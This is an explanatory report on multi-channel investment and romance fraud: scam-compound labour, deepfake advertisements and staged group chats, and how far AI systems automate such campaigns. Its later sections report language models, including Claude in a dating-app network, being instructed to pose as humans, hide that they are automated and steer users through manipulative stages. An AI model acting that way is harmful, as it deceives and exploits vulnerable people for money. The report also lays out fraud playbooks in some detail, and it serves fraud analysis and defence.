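# Multi-channel AI fraud and what it shows about persuasion by AI agents

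## How long-running online fraud works

Long-running online fraud is theft in which a criminal keeps in contact with a target for weeks or months before taking any large sum. The target sends the money willingly because they believe a false story. Security specialists call this social engineering, which means deceiving people into handing over money, access or information rather than breaking into a system. One of the most damaging forms is romance-baiting, in which the criminal builds an emotional bond with the target over weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. News reports often call it "pig butchering", from a Chinese expression that likens the victims to pigs fattened for slaughter. Some researchers avoid that name because they consider it dehumanising.

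A target usually meets such a fraud in several places, such as a dating app, a private chat, a video call and what looks like a trading app. Each of these is a channel, and a fraud in which one controller uses several channels to support the same false story is a multi-channel campaign. Criminals now hand part of the work to AI systems, which raises three questions. How do the channels combine to make a false story convincing? What do these campaigns show about AI systems that manipulate people over days or weeks, by bypassing their reasoning rather than appealing to it? Which tests of persuasion and social engineering can give developers and governments useful information about frontier models, the most capable current AI systems?

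### One case in three stages

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) divides romance-baiting into three stages, called Hook, Line and Sinker. Fraudsters contact many people and filter them in the Hook stage, build trust in the Line stage, and take the money in the Sinker stage. The case of Shreya Datta, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *She met her dream guy on Hinge* (2023), covers all three stages.

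In January 2023, Datta, a 37-year-old director at a multinational technology company near Philadelphia, met a man on the dating app Hinge who called himself Ancel Mali and said he was a wine trader from France. They soon moved to WhatsApp, and Mali deleted his Hinge profile, saying that he wanted to focus on her, which Datta found refreshing. People who have worked inside such frauds told Gressel and colleagues that moving to a private, encrypted chat begins to isolate the target and keeps the dating platform from monitoring the conversation. One worker said that the team persuaded targets to delete their dating apps because the team's own accounts there would soon change.

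Fraudsters also use the Hook stage to screen targets without their knowledge. A survivor of a different compound said that workers had to learn a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations, and that the team then used these details to decide whether to continue. Fraudsters look for money and for signs that a person will be easy to influence, such as loneliness, quick replies and little scepticism. They drop people who rarely answer or keep doubting, because the next stage takes weeks of work. It is not known how Mali's operators judged Datta, but she had a six-figure salary, a recent divorce and few deep ties in the city.

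Mali and Datta then moved to Line, where they chatted morning and night. In the first week he described a dream of "wealth freedom" and mentioned that he liked to follow the cryptocurrency market. He asked whether she had eaten, and admired her photographs from the cat shelter where she volunteered. A meeting always seemed close but never happened, because he said he had a business trip to San Francisco and then an uncle there with terminal cancer. Datta noticed that his written English was a little off and thought it was because he was French. They had two very short video calls, in which the camera did not linger on his face, and she thought she heard a French accent. A later AFP story in the Taipei Times (2024) said the fraud used deepfake video. The Inquirer's account, written within weeks of the discovery, mentions only a shy man and a badly aimed camera, so it is unclear how much technology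 the calls needed.

The stages overlap in practice. Datta made her first investment early in the courtship, after Mali sent her a link to an app that looked like the trading app of SoFi, a real financial company. The app had two-factor authentication and a customer service desk that answered her questions. She put in $1,000. Within minutes the screen showed $1,250, and she withdrew the whole balance without trouble, which cost the fraudsters $250. Datta had now tested the app much as a careful investor would, and had found no problem.

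After that the sums grew. An investment of $6,000 became $9,000 on the screen. Mali lent her $150,000 and urged her to sell her shares, take out personal loans and empty her 401(k), an American retirement account. When questions from her employer held up the 401(k), he grew angry. On Valentine's Day he sent flowers from a local shop, and the next day she cashed the account in. By the end of March she had invested $450,000, which the app showed as more than doubled. When she tried to withdraw it, she got a message saying that she must first pay a 10% "personal tax". Gressel and colleagues list invented fees like this, frozen accounts and "system errors" among the usual answers to a withdrawal request. Such a fee makes sense for the fraudsters because somebody who believes that more than $900,000 is waiting has a strong reason to pay once more. Instead of paying, Datta rang her brother, a lawyer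 in London. With the help of a private investigator, he found that the photographs showed a German fitness influencer.

OpenAI, which bans fraudsters from ChatGPT, divides online scams in general in a similar way. Its *Scam operations* (2025) distinguishes the "ping", or cold outreach, the "zing", in which the scammers try to stir up enthusiasm or panic, and the "sting", in which they extract money or information. Romance-baiting differs most from other fraud in the zing. A fake demand for unpaid tax frightens the victim and is over quickly, whereas Mali's operators spent most of three months on affection.

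### The compounds

No one has publicly identified the people who typed Mali's messages. Much fraud of this type comes from scam compounds, which are guarded sites in Southeast Asia where criminal syndicates house and control large workforces. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries. The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026) gives up to 300,000 for Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos alone. The first figure is a minimum and the second is a maximum for a different area, so 300,000 is best read as an order of magnitude.

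Recruiters find these workers with advertisements for ordinary-looking jobs. Amy Pope, the head of the UN migration agency, explained in UN News' *Forced online scams* (2026) that they look for people who speak good English and often hold degrees. On arrival, the recruits lose their passports and phones and cannot leave. Survivors told OHCHR about compounds of more than 500 acres with high walls, barbed wire, armed guards, and their own supermarkets, restaurants and casinos. Smaller operations occupy a hotel or a single apartment. Shifts could last 16 hours, sometimes 19, and some ran through the night to reach targets in other time zones.

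Workers in the compounds have to meet financial quotas. One Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to a harsher compound. A Bangladeshi had to sign an 18-month contract that required $200,000 in profit. A Sri Lankan survivor said managers punished workers who missed their targets by holding them in water tanks for hours. *Deepfakes, voice cloning and weaponised AI* reports that a raided centre in Manila contained a torture chamber for the same purpose. Deductions and debts kept people from buying their way out. None of the survivors OHCHR interviewed had received the full wage they were promised, and some families faced ransom demands.

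OHCHR interviewed only 19 survivors itself, though it also drew on written statements, other organisations' cases and interviews with officials. Individual figures such as the $9,500 are therefore examples, not industry norms. There is much stronger evidence that the people who deceive targets are often held captive, given quotas and subjected to violence, since survivors of different nationalities describe this in several countries. For that reason, OHCHR regards workers whom syndicates deceived, coerced or threatened into fraud as victims of trafficking.

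Southeast Asia remains the centre of the industry, with about 74% of known compounds in the Mekong region. But Humanity Research Consultancy's *The Scam Compounds Brief Special Issue* (August 2026) traces Chinese-speaking scam syndicates across 45 countries since 2010. Raids tend to move the business elsewhere. NPR's *Freed from Cambodia's scam compounds, trafficking victims face a new crisis* (2026) describes how Cambodia's recent crackdown emptied whole floors of Phnom Penh's towers and left thousands of freed workers stranded in the streets. In Myanmar, satellite images show at least 25 new compounds since a crackdown along the Thai border in autumn 2025, according to an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme "Frontline", published as ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026).

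The same investigation describes one worker, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian whom traffickers took to Myanmar. He wrote as "Ella", a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, and had four days to make each target fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people across dozens of profiles, while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in a month, or roughly 1,700 a day. At that rate, most of them can't have received much more than an opening message. The filtering that Gressel's informants describe makes such numbers workable, because only the few who respond well get long conversations.

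### How the syndicates divide the labour

The fullest account of who does what comes from Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and the other 30 held higher positions as team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers or AI specialists. For safety, the researchers took field notes instead of recording the interviews. Two of them independently sorted the same part of the material into themes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement). They found their informants through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the insiders are not a random sample of the workforce.

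Trafficking victims sketched the floor plans of one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, and personnel staff confirmed the numbers, which was enough to draw up a rough organisation chart. About 260 people (87%) worked on the Hook and Line stages. The other 40 or so (13%) handled general management, money laundering and the technical systems as well as the Sinker stage, so the group that takes the money must be smaller than 13% of the staff.

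In their abstract, Gressel and colleagues apply the 87% to scam labour in general, but a count from one division can't support that claim, since other compounds may split the work differently. There is broader evidence that the work is split, as 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers between groups of staff. Low-level workers handle a target until they have won the target's trust, and then must pass the target to more senior staff.

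This arrangement lets a syndicate use workers with no talent for fraud. New workers get formal training, a playbook and scripted dialogue, much of which they copy and paste. A Malaysian survivor recalled being taught to give the target "emotional value" and receiving some instruction in personality types. Each worker also gets a persona, an invented identity with a history and a manner of speaking. One survivor's persona was a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The managers had chosen that industry because most men would not ask about its details and because it made the woman seem too well off to want their money. The organisation owns these personas, and several workers may take turns writing as the same one.

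The Sinker stage requires different skills. A senior operator has to improvise, notice hesitation and answer resistance on the spot, while colleagues manage the false trading platform and move the proceeds. Insiders said that the syndicates reserve this stage for their most skilled people because it is short and a mistake can waste weeks of preparation. The fraud as a whole also needs orchestration, which means deciding which persona contacts which target, through which channel, when and with what aim. In the compounds, team leaders and managers do most of this work.

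### Where AI enters

Several AI terms recur in accounts of these frauds. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to produce fluent text. Fraudsters can use one to vary opening messages in the Hook stage and to translate and draft replies in the Line stage. A system prompt is a set of instructions that fixes a model's role, style and rules for a whole conversation, and it can keep the model in one persona throughout the Line stage. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps and can use tools such as browsers, email or payments, so a single agent could in principle handle a target from the first greeting through weeks of chat. A voice clone is artificial speech that imitates a particular person. Fraudsters can use it to make a first call under a false name or to keep up the persona in later calls. A deepfake video puts one person's face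 on another's moving image, and is most useful in the Line stage, when the target asks to see who has been writing.

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI to their interviews. All 34 insiders who answered them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. At least three quarters described each of four uses of AI: polishing the tone of a draft, translating, composing a reply from the chat history, and making brief video calls with a swapped face. Polishing and translation remove the kind of clue that Datta noticed in Mali's English. Fewer than 35% described anything closer to automation, such as machine-written greetings, shared collections of prompts, or trials in which one worker used a model to answer several targets at once.

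In most long-running online fraud that uses language models, a person still reads the target's messages and pastes in the model's replies. The researchers had heard of models automating the Hook stage, but not the Line stage or an entire fraud. They expect full automation to come, partly because their own AI agent won more trust than human partners did in a seven-day trial with volunteers. Their informants said it had not happened yet because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models.

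## Why several channels convince better than one

A fraudster who sends the same false offer through several channels reaches more people, but does not make the offer more believable. Graphika's *Deepfakes Seek Deep Pockets* (2026) describes 27 TikTok accounts that used deepfakes of the musician Jaden Smith to promise money to customers of large banks. Somebody who doubts one video gets no reason to believe it from the other 26 accounts.

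The channels in a multi-channel campaign serve different purposes, so one can settle a doubt that another raises. In Shreya Datta's case, the video calls settled doubts about who was writing to her, and the app's early payout settled doubts about the investment. The calls provided no evidence about the app, and she would have had little reason to install it without the chat.

### What each channel adds

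Chat holds the target's attention. It costs little, can go on for weeks, and lets the fraudster learn the target's doubts and choose what to show them next. But the target can't tell who is typing. Voice and video seem to remove that doubt, because most people trust themselves to recognise a face or a voice.

Websites, press releases and official filings suggest that a person represents a real institution. In August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, sued 38 supposed investment advisers over forms they had filed with it. According to the SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026), the forms listed business addresses in Colorado where the firms had no presence and named auditors that appear in no public register. Until the SEC removed the filings, a cautious investor who looked up one of these firms would have found it on a government website.

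An app also shows the target profits that grow over time. Because the figures appear in the target's own account, the target feels they have discovered the profits themselves rather than heard about them from the fraudster.

In a chat group, the target sees agreement from people who seem to have nothing to sell. There is some experimental evidence that this kind of pressure works even in a single email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing research, describes a field experiment in which 2,624 students at an American university each got one of 64 versions of a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving up passwords or other information). The email led to a fake university login page. Signs that other people were already doing the same thing, known as social proof, made students more likely to respond, while appeals to authority made them less likely to.

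### Deepfake advertisements

Many investment frauds now begin with an advertisement in which a famous person appears to recommend a trading scheme. Unit 42's *The Emerging Dynamics of Deepfake Scam Campaigns on the Web* describes dozens of these campaigns, which researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks traced in 2024. The scammers usually took a genuine video, most often of Elon Musk, added an artificial voice and altered the lips to match. They put the video on a website that collected names and phone numbers. A person then phoned the target and asked for about $250, and an app showed small profits. Some targets could withdraw a little money before the scammers began demanding fees.

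The deepfake in such a campaign only has to persuade someone to leave a phone number, because the caller and the app do the rest of the persuading.

More recent advertisements often lead to a group chat instead of a phone call. The SEC's *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams* summarises its case against the platform Morocoin and six other entities. Deepfake videos of well-known financial professionals drew people into WhatsApp "investment clubs". Each club had a "professor" who commented on the markets and an "assistant" who dealt with members, while other members posted screenshots of successful trades. The SEC alleges that the clubs sent investors to fake trading platforms and then charged them bogus fees to withdraw their money. The alleged loss was $14 million, according to The Record's *SEC sues crypto firms for defrauding investors out of $14 million*. In June 2026, police in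 the Indian state of Rajasthan warned of the same sequence of advertisement, group and app, according to *AI Deepfakes & Fake Investment Apps* (2026).

The security company Group-IB found a variant in which the trading platform was real. Advertisements with a deepfake of an Australian economist led to WhatsApp groups where organisers told members which share to buy through an ordinary broker. In one case, the organisers told members to buy at $24.79. The price rose as high as $27.87, which Group-IB attributes to the members' own purchases, and then fell to $14.27 as the organisers sold shares they had bought earlier. While the price was rising, anyone who checked the stock exchange, which the fraudsters did not control, would have seen the group's prediction coming true.

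### OPCOPRO step by step

The most detailed public account of a multi-channel investment fraud comes from the security company Check Point, which investigated OPCOPRO, an operation that began in October 2025. Check Point nicknamed it the "Truman Show" scam, after the film about a man who does not know his town is a television set.

The scam began with a text message, purportedly from a large financial firm, that promised a return of more than 70% on a share. Hackread's *New OPCOPRO Scam Uses AI and Fake WhatsApp Groups to Defraud Victim* identifies the firm as Goldman Sachs, which told Check Point that it had not sent the message. The message was crude, and the recipient's phone had flagged it as possible spam. The scammers reached other victims through Google advertisements or Telegram.

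A link in the message led to a Hebrew-language WhatsApp group of about 90 members. Two supposed experts, "Professor James" and his assistant "Lily", ran the group. Check Point found no trace of either outside the fraud. They published market commentary, answered questions and posted tables of profitable trades. The other members thanked them and never disagreed. Some also wrote privately to the target about their own profits, so the target seemed to hear the same claims from people who were not performing for the group.

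The trades did not stand up to checking. The group announced them only after the trading day had ended, and one used a price that the share never reached that day. But a target who looked up the company would have found several OPCOPRO websites, a registration as a money services business, references to SEC filings, and press releases on sites such as Digital Journal describing partnerships with well-known banks. The registrations were self-reported and did not authorise anyone to trade, and the press-release sites publish releases without checking them. Check Point found no coverage in any reputable financial outlet.

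This went on for weeks before the group offered access to an "institutional" AI trading platform, with promised returns of 370% to 700% within a few months. The target installed the app from Google Play or Apple's App Store, entered a government ID number, uploaded a photo of the ID and then deposited money or cryptocurrency. Many people take a listing in an official store as a sign that an app is safe. This one only displayed web pages from a server the fraudsters controlled, so they could show any balance they liked. It contained no trading logic, and nothing that a scan for malicious code would normally find. By the time Check Point published its findings, Google had removed the app but Apple had not.

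Check Point does not say how many people paid or how much they lost, so its account is good evidence of how the operation was built but does not show whether it worked better than simpler frauds.

### What Check Point saw and what it inferred

Check Point could examine the app, the server address, the websites and the press releases directly. It could also read the group's messages and test its members' phone numbers, which were unreachable and belonged to internet phone services. These findings strongly support its claim that one operation controlled the whole group.

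Check Point's claim about AI is less secure. The company "assesses" that language models wrote the conversations because Arabic or English words appeared in the middle of Hebrew sentences, and the messages had no typing errors or slang and arrived instantly. It also cites profile pictures with the lighting and symmetry typical of generated images, and argues that keeping up the deception by hand would take a large, disciplined workforce.

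The pictures probably came from an image generator. The messages are harder to judge, because workers who paste in text from a chatbot or translation program would leave many of the same traces, and the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed worked that way. Instant replies suggest automation, but a program can post prepared messages on a timetable without a language model. The argument about labour is weak, since the compounds of Southeast Asia already have large workforces under tight control. The cast of characters doesn't show that AI ran the group either, because the Morocoin clubs also had a professor, an assistant and boastful members, and the SEC's summary does not suggest that machines wrote their messages.

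Later reports presented the inference as fact. In 6abc's *"Truman Show Scam" bilking unsuspecting victims out of money*, a Check Point spokesman says there are "no real people in there". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Truman Show Operation Industrializes Investment Fraud* describes the members as AI-generated without qualification, and so does the OECD's *AI-Powered 'Truman Show Scam' Creates Synthetic Realities for Fraud*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. All three depend on Check Point, so they add no evidence to its original report. Check Point also sells a product that it says detected the app before Google removed it, so it has a reason to present the threat as new.

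### The Arup video call

An earlier theft shows the same principle with only two channels. In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, got a message, seemingly from the chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, according to Insurance Business' *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million*. His doubts went away after he joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The South China Morning Post reports that he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. The transfers totaled HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million according to Fortune (2024).

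Everyone on the video call except the employee was fake. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that the fraudsters had made the videos in advance from public recordings, and that the figures never interacted with the employee. The technology was therefore quite limited, and a simple question to the supposed chief financial officer might have exposed the fraud. The video worked because the message had raised a doubt, and the fraudsters supplied the confirmation that a suspicious employee will often look for. The Hong Kong office discovered the deception when it contacted headquarters, which the fraudsters did not control.

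OPCOPRO took weeks and surrounded its targets with strangers, while the Arup fraudsters needed only a message and a call because they impersonated people who already had authority over the employee.

### Four channels, one controller

A small calculation shows why confirmation from several channels can mislead even a careful person. Suppose that one trading offer in ten is genuine, so the odds that a given offer is genuine are 1:9. Suppose also that the target checks four things, such as the group, the website, the press coverage and the app, and that each is three times as likely to look right for a genuine offer as for a fraud. Under Bayes' rule, each independent check that looks right multiplies the odds by three. After one check the odds are 3:9, a probability of 25%. After four they are 81:9, or 90%.

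The second result depends on the checks being independent. Suppose each channel looks right for 90% of genuine firms and 30% of frauds. If the channels were independent, all four would look right for about 66% of genuine firms (0.9⁴) and 0.8% of frauds (0.3⁴), a ratio of 81. But if one controller makes all four, a fraud that can produce a good website can probably produce the rest. In the extreme case, every operation gets either all four right or none. All four then look right for 90% of genuine firms and 30% of frauds, so the ratio falls back to three and the probability that the offer is genuine is 25%.

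| How the target treats the four channels | Odds that the offer is genuine | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1:9 | 10% |
| As four independent sources | 9:1 | 90% |
| As the work of one controller, worth one source | 1:3 | 25% |

The numbers are invented, and real cases will rarely fall exactly at either extreme. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) shows that reports with a common origin need not be wholly redundant, although there is a limit to what they can add together. For example, getting an app into an official store is harder than sending a text message, so the listing may count as some evidence even when the same people are behind both. Four matching channels can also be weaker evidence than one. If fraudsters routinely build the full set and genuine brokers seldom recruit through WhatsApp groups, seeing all four is a reason for suspicion.

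Bara also proves that you cannot, in general, tell from the content of reports whether they are independent, because separate observations can produce identical reports and a single source can produce very different ones. In an experiment with a language model, a program for removing duplicates responded strongly to changes in the reports' wording but hardly at all to changes in the number of sources. A fraudulent group whose members all write differently may therefore still have one author. The similar style that Check Point noticed in OPCOPRO's messages is a useful clue, but its absence would prove little.

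People also tend to ignore that several messages share a source, even when the shared source is in plain view. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 Americans invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one. The other two groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. The four optimistic articles cited four different experts in one of these groups and the same expert in the other. Compared with the first group, four articles with four experts raised confidence in the optimistic view by 15 points on a 100-point scale, and four articles with one expert raised it by 13. The 2-point difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

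The readers could usually pick out the names they had seen, so they had not simply missed the repetition. The result held when the articles were student essays, and when the readers had to identify the sources before giving their opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term correlation neglect for this kind of mistake, in which people treat agreement between connected sources as independent support. The experiments concerned opinions about economic questions, with no money at stake, so the effect may not be the same size in fraud. But fraud victims have a harder task than these readers, because the fraudster hides the common source.

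The practical remedy is to use a channel that the other side did not provide. The SEC advises investors to call an adviser on a number from the firm's official disclosure document, not one from the chat. Arup's staff discovered the theft in much the same way. This check can still fail because official databases can contain false information entered by fraudsters, as the 38 false filings show.

### Staged offices before AI

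Fraud that used several mutually supporting channels also worked before AI, as we would expect if that support explains much of the persuasion. American swindlers of the early twentieth century ran the "big store", a rented room fitted out as a brokerage or betting office where the clerks and the other customers were all accomplices. The victim usually won a small sum first and then went home to fetch a larger one. The office made the scheme look like an established business, the other customers seemed to confirm that it was sound, and the early winnings made the profits seem real, as the balance on a screen does now.

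In September 2026 the SEC sued two supposed AI trading platforms that had taken more than $15 million from hundreds of investors, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026). The SEC called them high-tech versions of old-fashioned scams. Fake advisers and fake fellow investors filled the platforms' WhatsApp groups, and one platform posted invented trading profits in its clients' accounts.

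AI is unlikely to be what makes a false world convincing, since these older frauds worked without it. It could change what the staging requires. A big store needed premises and a cast who were in the room together, while one person can run several accounts in a chat group, even without AI. But we can't tell from these cases how much each part of the staging contributed, because a victim of the big store might have handed over the money to one persuasive swindler with no staging at all.

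### Measuring the effect of a second channel

There seems to be no controlled experiment that measures how much a second channel helps a fraud succeed. The nearest figures come from IBM's *Why phishing is still the top attack method*. IBM's security staff send fake phishing emails to the employees of client companies, with the companies' agreement. When they sent only a targeted email, 17.8% of recipients clicked. When they also phoned, 53.2% did. Stephanie Carruthers, who leads this work, recalls people saying "I thought that email you sent looked suspicious" and thanking her for the call. As in the Arup case, the second channel removed a doubt about the first.

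The threefold difference can't all be credited to the combination of channels. IBM does not say it assigned people to the two methods at random, so the companies or the emails may have differed. A call is also a second attempt, and a second email might have raised the rate as well. The caller was a skilled professional, and clicking a link is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

Other studies compare channels without combining them. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports a median click rate of 2% in phone-based tests and 1.4% in email tests. *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) tested email, text messages, phone calls and pop-up windows separately. Some participants distrusted the text messages because they thought such a request shouldn't come by text, so adding a channel can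 create doubts as well as remove them.

A proper test would give all participants the same false story and assign them at random to chat alone, chat with a call, chat with an app, or all three. It would also need a group that got a second round of chat, to separate the effect of a new channel from that of more contact. To protect participants' savings, researchers would have to use small stakes or a substitute for payment.

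## How much of a campaign AI runs

An "AI scam" can mean that a worker in a scam compound translates messages with ChatGPT, or that a program talks to thousands of people with no one monitoring the conversations. The target may not notice the difference, but only the second kind is much evidence of what an AI system can do to people by itself. It therefore matters how much of the work the AI did in each known case.

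### Four degrees of automation

Two questions separate the cases: who sends each message, and who decides what happens next. The answers give four degrees of automation.

1. AI helps a human writer. A person decides what to say and uses a model to translate it, polish it or make pictures to go with it.
2. AI proposes replies that a human sends. The model takes in the target's message and drafts an answer, which a person approves.
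3. AI converses alone and hands over to humans. Nobody checks each message, but people step in for certain tasks, such as a video call or the demand for money.
4. AI also does the orchestration. The model makes the decisions about personas, targets, channels and timing that managers make in a compound.

The third and fourth degrees are easy to confuse. If an operator sets in advance the stages every conversation must go through, a person has done that part of the orchestration, even if a model carries out each step. The same is true when ordinary software follows a fixed rule, such as asking for payment after a set number of messages.

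One campaign can combine several degrees of AI involvement, with a chatbot making the first contact and a person using a translation program doing the rest. The degree of AI involvement also doesn't measure harm. The Arup fraudsters took about $25 million using prepared video and, as far as anyone knows, no conversational AI.

### People who write with AI

Most of the documented cases belong to the first degree. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) covers scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI found that most were adding AI to their existing methods, and that all used it mainly to work faster and on a larger scale. Most requests were for simple tasks such as translation. A scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to draft announcements, organise schedules and assign desks and dormitory places.

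One of the Cambodian networks sent bulk text messages, one of which reached an OpenAI investigator, inviting people to WhatsApp groups where about six accounts discussed investments. One account played the expert, and the others played investors with varying experience and confidence. The scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. To a target, it would have looked much like OPCOPRO's group, where Check Point inferred that language models wrote the messages. A lively group of invented investors is therefore compatible with the first degree, so OPCOPRO can't be placed on the scale with any confidence.

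Newer cases look similar. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network that probably worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city known for scam compounds. Its members ran romance, investment, gambling and fake police schemes at the same time and often combined them. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, build personas, and produce images of forged passports, legal notices and a cryptocurrency trading screen. People still conducted the fraud. Some may have let the model compose whole replies, which would be the second degree, but OpenAI's description does not make this clear.

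OpenAI also found a network that preyed on people who had already lost money to fraud. Its members posed as lawyers and as the FBI's internet crime unit and offered to recover the losses for a fee, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). They mostly used ChatGPT to translate private messages, sometimes asking for a reply in American English or in a lawyer's style. They also generated fake bar association membership cards.

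The evidence for these placements is fairly direct, because OpenAI could examine what the users typed and what ChatGPT produced. OpenAI knows much less about the results. In the Poipet case, it estimates from the scammers' own messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, but it says it can't verify the losses.

### Replies that a person sends

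Some scammers in OpenAI's October 2025 cases gave the model more to do. A Cambodian operation had ChatGPT write detailed biographies for fake investment experts. Its workers then often pasted in messages that seemed to come from targets and asked the model to continue the conversation as the persona. This left the content of the replies to the model, though a person still had to copy them into the chat.

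Others have turned this arrangement into a product. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a bot on the messaging service Telegram that its makers marketed for romance scams. The bot offered Anthropic's Claude models alongside those of other companies, and its makers advertised Claude as the "high EQ" (emotional intelligence) model. In one example, a user asked the bot for a compliment to send to a potential victim.

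The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, which is not a count of the people defrauded. Anthropic does not say how many of those users chose Claude, but the figure does show a market for such help outside any single compound.

There is also evidence from inside the compounds. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examines two sets of software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had named in interviews. Di Girolamo's employer, C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates security threats, downloaded some of the tools and analysed their source code to see which AI models they used. One was a translation platform for more than 100 languages, with a role-play chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Users could give the chatbot information about an industry, which may have let a worker with little schooling pose as a specialist.

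The other set included a program for managing chats on 15 platforms from one place. It offered automatic AI-written replies and let one scammer pass a target on to another. Automatic replies would count as the third degree if nobody checked them. But source code shows only that a feature exists, and Di Girolamo does not report how many workers used automatic replies or for how much of a conversation.

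Another tool in the same set monitored the workers with AI. It used more than 20 models to analyse what employees did at their computers, and it tracked changes of emotion in the targets' replies. Di Girolamo thinks managers probably used this to check whether workers were meeting their quotas. AI therefore helped manage the fraud as well as write the messages, although nothing suggests that it chose the targets or decided when to ask them for money.

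The Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) reports that scammers who bought tools of this kind took in tens of millions of dollars, according to the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs. That figure is the buyers' total proceeds, and nobody has worked out what they would have earned without the tools.

Eric Huber, who leads adversary intelligence work at TD Bank, demonstrated similar software at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Witts (2026), in *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams*, reports that one app let an operator load a victim's profile and an invented persona so that its suggested replies would suit both. It also had built-in voice cloning. Another app tracked how far each fraud had progressed and set workers a daily quota of contacts.

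In Witts' paraphrase, Huber emphasised that the tools do not automate attacks. Witts also quotes Huber directly as saying that they "help some poor person do the scamming" by creating the most effective responses. This clearly describes the second degree, and it matches what the 34 insiders told Gressel and colleagues about their own use of ChatGPT. But Huber was talking about software made for the compounds, so the remark can't be applied to every fraud that uses AI.

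### A chatbot at the front, people behind it

A fraud against Indonesian men reached the third degree in its opening stage. OpenAI, which calls it Operation "Date Bait", published the case in February 2026 and says it was very probably based in Cambodia. The scammers bought social media advertisements for a fake dating and escort service, aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements linked to an AI chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram.

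The receptionist persona continued there, but OpenAI found that its messages came from a mix of automation and human operators using ChatGPT. The men were invited to join dating platforms, where a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulated fictitious clients on their prizes. Once a man trusted the receptionist, a human "mentor" took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the man to complete "tasks", each costing more than the last. Finally, the scammers invented more fees to extract one large payment, which they called the "kill".

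The fraud became less automated as the sums grew, much as the compounds keep their most skilled staff for the Sinker stage. The chatbot handled many men who had not yet paid anything, so the scammers lost little when it gave a clumsy answer.

ChatGPT also produced daily status reports for the network, listing each victim's name and status, the staff assigned to them, and an estimate of how much they could still be made to pay. People still coordinated the campaign. OpenAI says that the scammers calculated the estimates themselves, and the network had separate human departments for finding targets, receiving them and supervising the work.

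The evidence for automation is good because the network included a customer of OpenAI's API, which lets software send requests to a model without a person typing them. The evidence on scale is weaker. OpenAI writes that the network was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but this estimate comes from the scammers' own inputs, which also suggest income of thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not confirm either figure.

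### The dating-app network

The largest documented case of AI holding conversations on its own is a network of dating apps that Anthropic tracks as GTG-15001. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), an app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to play most of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found about 2.36 million messages in conversations between more than 4,700 AI personas and at least 25,000 people.

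The apps targeted users in the United States, who swiped through a feed of profiles. About three in four profiles were Claude personas and the rest were real people, but users could not tell which were which. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, which users bought coins to refill. Romance-baiting uses weeks of conversation to set up a large theft, but this studio charged for the conversation itself, so it could earn money from anyone who wanted to keep talking.

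The studio instructed Claude never to reveal that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed sequence of stages. Other software made the app seem busier by generating fake likes and profile visitors and supplying recorded "video" when no real person was available. It also tracked users who had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot.

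The real people on the apps were gig workers the studio recruited by invitation. It paid them for each message, video call and time they followed a user back on social media. In their chats, a smaller model from another company proposed three replies and the worker tapped one. The same app therefore used both the second and third degrees of automation. A worker's tap also overrode any reply Claude was about to send, so Claude may have answered for workers who were slow or absent.

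A model could handle the chat, but the studio hired humans to provide the live calls and genuine social media accounts that would satisfy users who wanted proof. After one such call, a user had some reason to trust the other profiles too, although Claude ran most of them.

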